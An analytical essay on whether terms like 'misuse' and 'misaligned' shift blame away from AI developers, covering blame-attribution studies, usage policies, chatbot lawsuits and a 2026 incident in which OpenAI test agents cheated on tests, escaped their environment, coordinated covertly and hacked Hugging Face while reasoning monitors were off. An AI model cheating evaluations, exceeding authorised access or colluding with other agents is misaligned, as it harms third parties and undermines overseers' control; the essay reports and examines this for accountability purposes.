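Two studies have tested whether human-like language about AI changes whom people hold responsible. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, asked 122 American students to read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version the chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". The other version presented the chatbot as the company's instrument and began with the company creating it. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100:

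| Party | Average when the AI is the agent | Average when the AI is an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The average ratings hardly differ between versions, and the company's is slightly higher when the AI is the agent, contrary to what critics of such language would expect. Petersen and Almor nonetheless conclude, from a statistical model that includes each reader's experience with AI, that the agentive version made all readers hold the company less responsible. They had good reason not to rely on averages, because many ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100. But if every kind of reader had blamed the company less, the average should have fallen. In a model like theirs, the main estimate describes readers at one particular level of experience, and the effect can be different for other readers.

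Their finding about the AI itself is more believable. Students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the text presented it as an agent, while more experienced students did not.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger test with 815 people in the United States. Most of them read seven or eight pages adapted from published articles, which described language models or recommendation systems in either human-like or plain terms. For example, one version called recommendation systems "smart engines" that make predictions, while the other called them algorithms that "companies use to make predictions". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by their responsibility for the harm in short examples.

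The human-like language made no substantial difference to people's views, including these rankings. A separate group of 97 people did shift their opinions of AI after reading articles warning of catastrophe, so one sitting can be long enough to change people's minds.

This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect, though a ranking can miss smaller ones. Someone who goes from assigning the developer 90% of the blame to assigning it 50% may still rank the developer first. The articles also described AI in general rather than the particular harms that people then judged. Hou and colleagues add that years of reading such language might have an effect that one session doesn't.

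### Whether blaming the machine excuses people

Critics of "misalignment" assume that when people blame a machine, they blame its makers less. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested how people assign blame in three studies with 1,153 participants. In one story, a technology firm's AI system rejects a job applicant. In the others, a hospital's system decides that an emergency patient can wait, and in some versions the patient dies. Participants rated separately, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI, its developer and its user deserved. The "user" is the firm or the hospital, which is closer to a deployer than to someone typing into a chatbot.

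Participants blamed the developer more when the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, such as that the applicant was a woman. They blamed the hospital more when the patient died. How much they blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought a machine could deserve blame.

Participants who stressed the AI's own part in the decision blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did, and they also blamed its developer about 0.3 points more. This is only a correlation, and some people may be more inclined to blame everyone. But it counts against the idea that people who blame the AI more must blame the developer less.

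In the last study, Lima and colleagues told some participants that the hospital's system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. A company might say something similar about a misaligned model. The information had no significant effect on blame. However, it also barely changed how much control people thought the developer had, so the study can't show how people assign blame when they believe the developer had less control.

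Other researchers have found that blame for people can fall. Psychologists call attributing mental capacities to something "mind perception", and Freire and colleagues distinguish two kinds: agency, such as planning and self-control, and experience, such as feeling pain. In a 2024 study by Joo, people who saw a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable, according to Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). This could fit Lima and colleagues' results if seeing a mind in the AI mainly excuses the person working alongside it and not the company that built it.

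Experiments on shared-control cars, which a person and a computer drive together, also give mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a paper on how mock jurors assign fault for harm from generative AI, reviews some of this work. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less when both drivers had made mistakes, which fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Both the person and the car made mistakes in the Tempe crash and the Tesla case. But Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested.

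Blaming someone is also different from expecting them to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites another study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm from machines, but expected developers to pay more. A label such as "misuse" could therefore make people angrier at a user without changing who they think should compensate the victim.

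### Who is to blame for a manipulative chatbot

The reasons people give can suggest why they blame different parties in different cases. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each compared manipulative and neutral replies in eleven situations and said who was responsible for any manipulation.

When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When a chatbot gave academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. When a chatbot flattered someone about their intelligence, six participants blamed the user because they thought users should be more sceptical.

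One explanation is that people blame the company for behaviour that looks designed and the model for behaviour that looks like a malfunction. Some participants said the company must have intended the chatbot's behaviour, while others mentioned bias in the model or a technical problem. If this explanation is right, calling a behaviour "misaligned" could reduce blame for the company, since the word implies that nobody wanted the behaviour. But the situations differed in many other ways, and with 34 young participants the counts are only suggestive.

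Disclaimers made some people less certain about who was responsible. One participant held both the model and the company responsible but said that a disclaimer "puts the company in a grey area". Maitra and colleagues had complained about notices like this, and such a notice seems to have worked on at least this participant. Shi and colleagues report that other participants saw disclaimers as attempts to deflect blame.

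### Misuse and misalignment as different events

Carro and Lagnado came closest to testing the two disputed categories directly. In their main story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system hacks into bank accounts. They wrote several versions that varied who had chosen what. About 160 British and American participants each read one version, and the table gives the average blame they assigned on a scale from 0 to 100.

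| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek power, and hacked to get money | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The top row shows misuse, and the other two show misalignment. People blamed whoever had chosen the crime. They blamed a power-seeking AI no more than one that chose a criminal way to carry out a harmless instruction. This gives some reason to doubt that people would blame an AI more because it seems "rogue".

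These participants could blame only the user or the AI, because the story had no developer. Some of the blame they gave the AI may have been meant for the company that built it. In a later study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer. Participants considered the developer an important cause of the harm and the user less of one, but they considered the AI as much of a cause as before.

This is the best experimental support for the criticism of the term "misuse". People seem to see the user as more of a cause when an account mentions only the user than when it also mentions the developer. The support is limited, though, because the finding is about causes, and people can see someone as a cause without thinking they should be punished or pay. The longer account also gave participants new information about the developer, so the two accounts differed in more than wording.

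Carro and Lagnado changed what happened, so their experiment can't test the critics' claim that labels change blame when the events stay the same. No published experiment seems to have described the same AI harm to different groups as "misuse", as the work of a "misaligned" or "rogue" system, and as a company's decision. Without that test, nobody can say whether these particular words affect blame, or by how much.

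The test would be fairly easy to run. One group of readers would get the same story about the chatbot that helped an arsonist, including the safety tests its maker dropped, and only the label in the headline would vary. They would rate how much the man, the company and the chatbot are each to blame, and say how much of the neighbour's $100,000 loss the company should pay. A second group would see the same headlines but would not be told about the dropped tests. If the label changes only the second group's answers, disclosing what the company did would be a better remedy than changing the vocabulary.

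Such a study should be larger than most so far. If a label affected blame half as much as Fausey and Boroditsky's verbs did, researchers would need about 225 readers per headline for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Petersen and Almor had about 60 per version.

### What experts expect of developers

People who work on AI risk hear these labels more often than anyone, so if the labels hid the developer's part, these experts might be expected to overlook developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should be responsible for addressing 24 kinds of risk from the repository by Slattery and colleagues. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts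 completed all of them.

The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). For nearly all the risks, developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study counts as one kind of actor. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues report that users had at most moderate responsibility, although their discussion describes users, deployers and infrastructure providers as having "moderate to high" responsibility for many risks.

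The experts agreed especially strongly about developers' responsibility for malicious use and for the safety of AI systems. These categories roughly match what other taxonomies call misuse and accidents or misalignment, respectively. So experts can classify a risk as malicious use and still consider the developer mainly responsible for preventing it. One expert compared AI developers to social media platforms, saying that individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation but that "the platforms should bear the brunt of our concern".

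The result is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' case, that anyone who sorts risks by source overlooks the developer. It is weaker evidence on whether the labels have a smaller effect. The questionnaire listed developers beside every risk, which reminded the experts of them each time, whereas a news report about "AI misuse" may not mention them. Every expert also saw the same descriptions of the risks, and perhaps they would have rated developers even higher, or users lower, if those descriptions had named companies.

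The ratings also concern the duty to prevent future harm, which is only one kind of responsibility. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to consider who ought to act, who has the skills and resources to act, and who contributes to the harm, and then to combine these into one rating. Someone can therefore get a high rating because they are able to prevent a harm, even if they are not at fault for it.

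The public might answer quite differently. These experts had worked or published on AI risk, and many volunteered for a long survey about it. They also had time to read one another's arguments, while most people form a view of an incident from a headline or short video.

In court, by contrast, a judge or jury has to decide whether a particular company broke a legal duty to a particular victim, using evidence about what the company knew and did. Each side's lawyers choose their own words, which the other side can challenge. The experts' view that developers should prevent misuse might help persuade a legislature to create such a duty, but it doesn't establish that a company already owes one.

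## Terms of service and the misuse defence in court

Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts a contract that the developer wrote. Its acceptable use policy lists what the user may not do, and other clauses set out who pays if something goes wrong. When a user breaks the policy and somebody gets hurt, the developer can plead misuse as a defence in court. Several courts now have to decide how far that defence protects the developer.

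### How the contract divides responsibility

Companies that raise the misuse defence rely mainly on five kinds of clause in their terms of service. The table applies typical versions of them to the invented case in which a chatbot helped a man burn down his neighbour's workshop.

| Clause | What the user agrees to | Effect in the arson case |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Not to use the system for violence, fraud or other listed purposes | The man is in breach, and the company can close his account |
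| User's warranties | That he is old enough, for example, and will obey the law | The company can say he broke a promise |
| Disclaimer | To take the service "as is" and rely on it at his own risk | He will find it harder to complain that the chatbot fed his delusions |
| Liability cap | To claim no more than a small sum or his recent fees | If he sues, he can recover very little |
| Indemnity | To cover the company's losses when other people sue over his use | If the neighbour wins damages from the company, it can try to get the money back from him |

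The neighbour is not a party to this contract, so it can't reduce what the company owes him. The indemnity only changes who ultimately bears the loss, and it is worth little if the user has no money. The terms matter much more when the injured person is the user.

Leading developers have drafted these clauses differently. In the versions in force during 2025, OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, while Anthropic required them to be 18. OpenAI capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater, so someone paying $20 a month could claim at most $240. Google's general terms for American customers had a similar cap with a minimum of $200. OpenAI and Google asked only business customers for an indemnity. The licences for Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, require every user to indemnify Meta against "any claim by any third party"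 arising from their use.

Courts don't enforce all of these terms. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and its supreme court held in 1963 that a manufacturer can't define the scope of its own responsibility for defective products. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is unsettled. If it does, a $240 cap probably won't limit a claim for an injury caused by a defect, but the company has a better chance of relying on its terms if the chatbot counts only as a service.

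### What 30 policies forbade in 2024

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) is the fullest study of the policies, though it describes them only as they stood in April 2024. Klyman went through the policies of 30 developers line by line and found 127 categories of forbidden use. Anthropic's policy had 69 of these, OpenAI's had 46, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six.

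All 30 developers banned illegal content, but otherwise their rules differed widely. Twenty-six explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, while 21 explicitly prohibited child sexual abuse material. Klyman infers from this that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. Only seven mentioned weapons, and only four mentioned content that promotes eating disorders. Someone who uses several chatbots could easily break a rule without knowing it, which Klyman calls accidental misuse.

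Developers disclosed little about how they enforced these rules. Of 14 developers in an earlier transparency exercise, ten disclosed some general information about enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave reasons for their decisions. Google disclosed that it had never taken action under its policy on generative AI. Twelve of the 30 developers published their main model's weights and mostly couldn't see what people did with the copies. They might not have been able to sue either, because their policies were part of copyright licences and it is unclear whether copyright protects models. The law article *AI Terms of Use* (2025) starts from the same difficulty. People who think in terms of land assume that whoever hands something over can set conditions on its use, while those who think in terms of intellectual property assume that someone who doesn't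 own a thing can't control it.

Klyman argues that the policies shift responsibility, including legal liability, from developers and deployers to users, who are often the wrong people to bear it. It may be reasonable to hold a ban on self-harm content against someone who spreads such material maliciously, but it makes much less sense to hold it against a vulnerable person who turns to the model for help. That person is unlikely to have read the policy and probably isn't thinking about breach of contract.

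Klyman's study supports the claim about what the contracts are meant to do, but it can't show whether they succeed, because Klyman read policies and didn't examine lawsuits.

### What usage policies are good for

Klyman also gives reasons to keep the policies. Companies employ lawyers who read contracts, so a business that builds on a model will probably obey its policy even if the developer would never discover a breach. Most individuals don't want to make forbidden content, and Klyman doubts that a policy would change the average individual's behaviour. But a written policy lets the developer slow down or close the account of someone who breaks it. Without one, a banned customer could complain that the company had taken his money and then refused to serve him.

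A policy also guides developers as they build the model. They remove forbidden material from training data and train models to refuse requests that would break the rules. Klyman quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes both steps. Uses that hardly any developer forbids get less of this filtering and training. On this view, the list of prohibited uses defines what the safeguards should prevent, and a developer without one would find it harder to decide what its model should refuse.

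This defence is convincing, but only for some of the clauses. A ban on planning violence is useful to the public. A $100 liability cap doesn't prevent any harm, and an indemnity from an individual user prevents very little. A good reason for having a rule also doesn't settle what follows when someone breaks it, because a company that forbids a use may still have a duty to guard against it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

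Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork the previous September and had come to confide in it. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman.

The parents make seven claims in the *First Amended Complaint* from their law firm, Edelson PC. Four are about ChatGPT as a product. The parents allege that its design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of the dangers, and they bring each claim under both strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and negligence. The fifth claim alleges unfair business practices. The last two are for wrongful death and for the losses that Adam could have sued over had he lived.

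The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to rely on it instead of his family, gave him information about suicide and validated his plans. They attribute this to OpenAI's decisions. They say the company, facing competition from Google and others, launched GPT-4o with features meant to create dependence, such as a lasting memory of personal details and a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt. Until May 2024, OpenAI instructed the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. Five days before the launch, according to the complaint, the company replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". It allegedly loosened the instructions again in February 2025. The parents say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

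Adam's parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT itself mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". By their account, the cause was neither misuse nor misalignment, because they say the model did what the company had built it to do.

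OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of its main points, that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. As a fallback, OpenAI argued that if anything about ChatGPT did count as a cause, the harm resulted at least in part from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Futurism.

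OpenAI relied on its contract with users when it argued in court that a teenager's misuse of ChatGPT was to blame for his suicide. It pointed out that its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. It also cited the clause that limits its liability, as Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports.

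The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He told Claims Journal (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, doesn't mention misuse or the terms of service. In it, the company offers sympathy, says that the family quoted the chats selectively, and explains that it gave the court the transcripts under seal. So OpenAI used the label in court, where it could affect liability, but not in its public statement. Defence lawyers routinely plead every available argument, and one they leave out early may be hard to raise later. Still, this is the clearest case so far of a developer using the word "misuse" to move legal responsibility to a user.

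### Whether the misuse defence fits the case

In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if the use was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore be treated as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI will struggle to prove this in Adam's case because it had written a rule against self-harm and instructions for conversations about it. The rule helps OpenAI show that Adam's use was unauthorised, but it weakens the argument that the use was unforeseeable.

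OpenAI has stronger arguments that don't depend on its terms of service. A jury can still reduce the award for Adam's own share of the fault, and courts have often, though not always, treated suicide as an act that breaks the chain of causation. The parents also have to prove that Adam would probably have lived if the model had behaved differently, which his history makes harder. The 100 or more suggestions to seek help could support either side, since they may show that the safeguards worked, or that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

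OpenAI has meanwhile added parental controls and alerts to parents when a teenager seems to be in distress, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. The company has accepted a duty to prevent such harm in future, but denies that it owes anything for the harm in this case.

The case has moved slowly, and no judge or jury is reported to have ruled on the misuse defence. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to combine it with similar suits, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that Murphy put them on hold until a trial judge took over.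 The trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Rulings elsewhere give the families some encouragement. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes two cases in which courts asked whether particular software features work like parts of an ordinary product, such as a warning or a safety mechanism, without deciding whether all software is a product. The guide adds that a company may eventually win on the law and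 still have to hand over its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before trial. Similar documents damaged the tobacco companies in court.

### When the user hurts someone else

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit in state court concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and another, which his estate brought in federal court, concerns whether it contributed to his. Both cases involve the same conversations, but the misuse defence would be different in each. Against Soelberg's estate, OpenAI can argue that he was at fault for his own injury and had accepted its terms. In the case over Adams's death, the question is whether a third person's crime displaces the company's responsibility, and her family can answer that she had no part in his chats. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't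 be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case while the state case went ahead. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything, and did not decide who was to blame.

On the day of that order, a state judge required OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing in May. His former girlfriend had sued OpenAI, alleging that he used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions about her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The requirement was temporary and did not settle liability. But it shows that a court can require something of the developer even if the user is the main wrongdoer, and that victims can ask a court to make companies use the power to close accounts that they have under their usage policies.

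The largest group of cases concerns the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia on 10 February 2026. An 18-year-old killed two relatives at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged her account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. After the shooting, the company said it had banned the account for breaking its usage policy but had judged that the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

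Families of seven victims sued in April. Thirty more people who were at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, sued in September, accusing executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province itself sued on 21 September. It says that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted by Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It alleges that safety staff recommended making that call and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. This allegation comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province wants OpenAI to change how it handles such conversations and to help pay for a new school,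 mental health care and other costs, much as American states claimed their costs from tobacco companies.

British Columbia's complaint is about what OpenAI did after it had found the misuse and, by its own account, banned the user. Calling the killings misuse doesn't answer that complaint, because nobody disputes that the killer was responsible for them. The difficult issue is whether a company that learns of a danger in this way has a legal duty to report it. If a developer flagged 10,000 accounts a year for talk of violence and ten of their owners later attacked someone, reporting every account would give the police 999 harmless people for each dangerous one. A narrower rule would depend on what the conversations contained, and the province's attorney general says that OpenAI has refused to share the killer's with the province (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s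 chat history*).

OpenAI has disputed this duty in another case, brought by a widow who says ChatGPT helped plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has replied that the constitutional protection of free speech doesn't shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI's argument that it could not have known would be weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where its staff had at least seen warning signs. No court is reported to have ruled on the misuse argument in either set of cases.

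### The states' suits over harm to children

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is deception. The states say that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and supporting delusions. They also object to how the company collected children's data. As evidence of deception, they cite guardrails that are easy to get around, an unfulfilled promise to spend more computing power on safety research, and the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over. Several complaints go beyond chatbots to cover the hacking by OpenAI's agents in July, over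 which California has sued separately.

Blaming users is a weak defence against a claim of deception. The Florida Attorney General relies on both the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and common law. Whether an advertisement was misleading doesn't depend on whether a teenager broke the rules after believing it. The states also never agreed to the terms of service. OpenAI's disclaimers could still serve as evidence that it told people about the risks. The company says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The eight newest suits were less than two months old in early December, and their claims about OpenAI remain allegations.

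### Grok and the sexualised images

Regulators responded to the dispute over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than the courts have in the ChatGPT cases. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X, which xAI then owned, asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or nearly naked. Grok posted the results in public replies. Musk and X's safety team wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

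The user deserves blame for choosing the victim and requesting the picture. But the company's system created the picture as well as publishing it. The comparison with uploading overlooks this because it treats Grok as a tool and the user as the only author. The company could also limit what Grok did. X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it announced that it had blocked Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothes.

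Regulators pursued the company even after it had promised to punish users. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general sent xAI a demand to stop a few days later, and the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Opening an investigation isn't a finding that anyone broke the law, but evidently none of the three thought the promise settled the matter.

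The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required users to bring their claims there. The chatbot company's contract did not bind the neighbour in the arson case because he had never agreed to it. But on a service with hundreds of millions of users, many people harmed by somebody else's request will have accounts of their own, and the company can try to hold them to its terms.

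Since 2 December 2026, the EU's ban on AI systems that make such images has put part of the duty on the developer, regardless of what its usage policy forbids.

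## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the dispute over "rogue" agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being told to. OpenAI and its critics describe the event very differently but rely largely on the same published facts. This makes the incident more useful for judging labels than a comparison of the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, whose facts differed.

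### What OpenAI admitted

The main public explanation is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published on 26 August with a longer technical report. The agents were taking a hard cybersecurity test, and OpenAI concluded that they attacked outside systems mainly to cheat on it. The company called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It presented the incident as a warning that capable agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

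OpenAI identified four patterns of misaligned behaviour. Its two documents also mention something the company did, or had not yet done, that probably contributed to each:

| Pattern | OpenAI's part in it |
|---|---|
| Cheating on tests | Training reinforced the cheating |
| Persisting with tasks that seemed impossible | It had trained the main model to be persistent, then set 898 tasks, of which its models had never solved 198 |
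| Communicating without permission | It had trained models to work in teams, and believes the habit spread from there |
| Adopting other agents' goals | It had not taught its models well enough to distrust unauthorised instructions |

These are mostly decisions about training, which the term "misalignment" can cover. OpenAI discussed its safeguards separately, as a further cause. It had switched off some of them to find out what the models could do without them. Removing refusals made sense for that purpose, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it declines to try. But the purpose didn't justify leaving out the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, since an agent can show its abilities while being monitored. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors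 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI described the missed warnings differently in two documents published the same day. In the blog post, it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, it wrote that they "could have". By writing "should", OpenAI admitted that it ought to have responded earlier, not only that it was possible to do so.

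### Sixty-four days of decisions

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They argue that a model has no intent and that its outputs result from human decisions, so investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it". In a longer report for Princeton University's technology policy centre, they propose the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards that a company has to answer for.

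To support this, they list what OpenAI's staff knew and did between 26 May and 29 July:

| Date | Nguyen and colleagues | Where OpenAI's account differs |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Staff saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but shut nothing down | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network, and staff advised that the test could continue | Staff investigated the alert before giving this advice |
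| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests | It took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked known weaknesses, and doesn't call the fixes partial |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | No important difference |
| 19–29 July | After a new alert, OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down the research models, and found one version still running on 29 July | It began stopping the tests on 19 July and blocked them completely on 20 July |

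Some of the differences favor OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues write that the company took about nine weeks to stop its experiments, but the tests behind the attack stopped after about eight. In their heading for 26 May, they write that OpenAI "ignored" the warning signs, which is their interpretation. Under 27 June, they report that some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that traffic dates from 8 to 13 July. Staff who let the test continue in June hadn't seen anything on that scale.

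These corrections don't change the most damaging entries. On 27 June, by OpenAI's own account, responders had worked out that the agents were using an internal system as a message board and as a route into the wider network, but still advised that the run didn't need to stop. Ten days later the company restarted the tests after finding a serious break-in by its own agents. Leaders' ignorance of the message board may excuse them personally, but it doesn't excuse the company, which decides how its teams pass on warnings.

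Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Journalists still noticed the company's part despite the word "misaligned", and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with OpenAI's failure to act. OpenAI's August account is mostly not agency laundering, because the company disclosed many of its own decisions.

### Whether both accounts can be true

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, called the incident a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure", in addition to the misalignment. On this view, the company was careless and is responsible for failing to contain the model, even though nobody intended the model's behaviour.

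The evidence that OpenAI didn't intend the attack is strong. METR found that the agents were told to use only one specified weakness in the software they had to break into, and were warned that any other method would fail. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and then did it anyway. Others found the message board and refused to join in.

That variation is a problem for the claim by Nguyen and colleagues that outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". Human decisions explain why the agents had the opportunity, and partly why they were so persistent, but not why one agent joined the attack and another didn't. Engineers who want fewer agents to join such attacks still have to study the model's behaviour.

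Nguyen and colleagues have stronger support for their claim that there is no evidence the agents couldn't be controlled. In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. Even with a 100-fold reduction, about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face might still have done so, though with far less help from one another.

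OpenAI's remedies suggest that it accepts both explanations. It is training models to stop when a task is broken, which addresses their behaviour. It has also changed how staff oversee tests, with clearer rules on who can halt a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

So I would not treat the two accounts as rivals about what happened.

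They differ over where an inquiry should begin, and that affects what it finds. Starting from the agents leads to rewards and training data, while starting from the company leads to questions OpenAI hasn't answered publicly, such as who decided to run these tests without monitors and whether anyone argued against restarting them on 7 July.

### What the independent investigators left out

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could not answer those questions either. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

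OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the design of the test contributed. None was about decisions by OpenAI's staff. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, the extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warning and the later attack on the company's own systems.

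Outsiders have therefore checked what the agents did, but the account of what the company did comes mostly from the company itself. This supports the worry that an inquiry into model behaviour can overlook management's role. METR acknowledged these limits. It also disclosed that OpenAI could remove non-public information, and that METR had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts.

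A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has, which investigated the Tempe crash. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to have access to training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

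### "Rogue" in the press and in Congress

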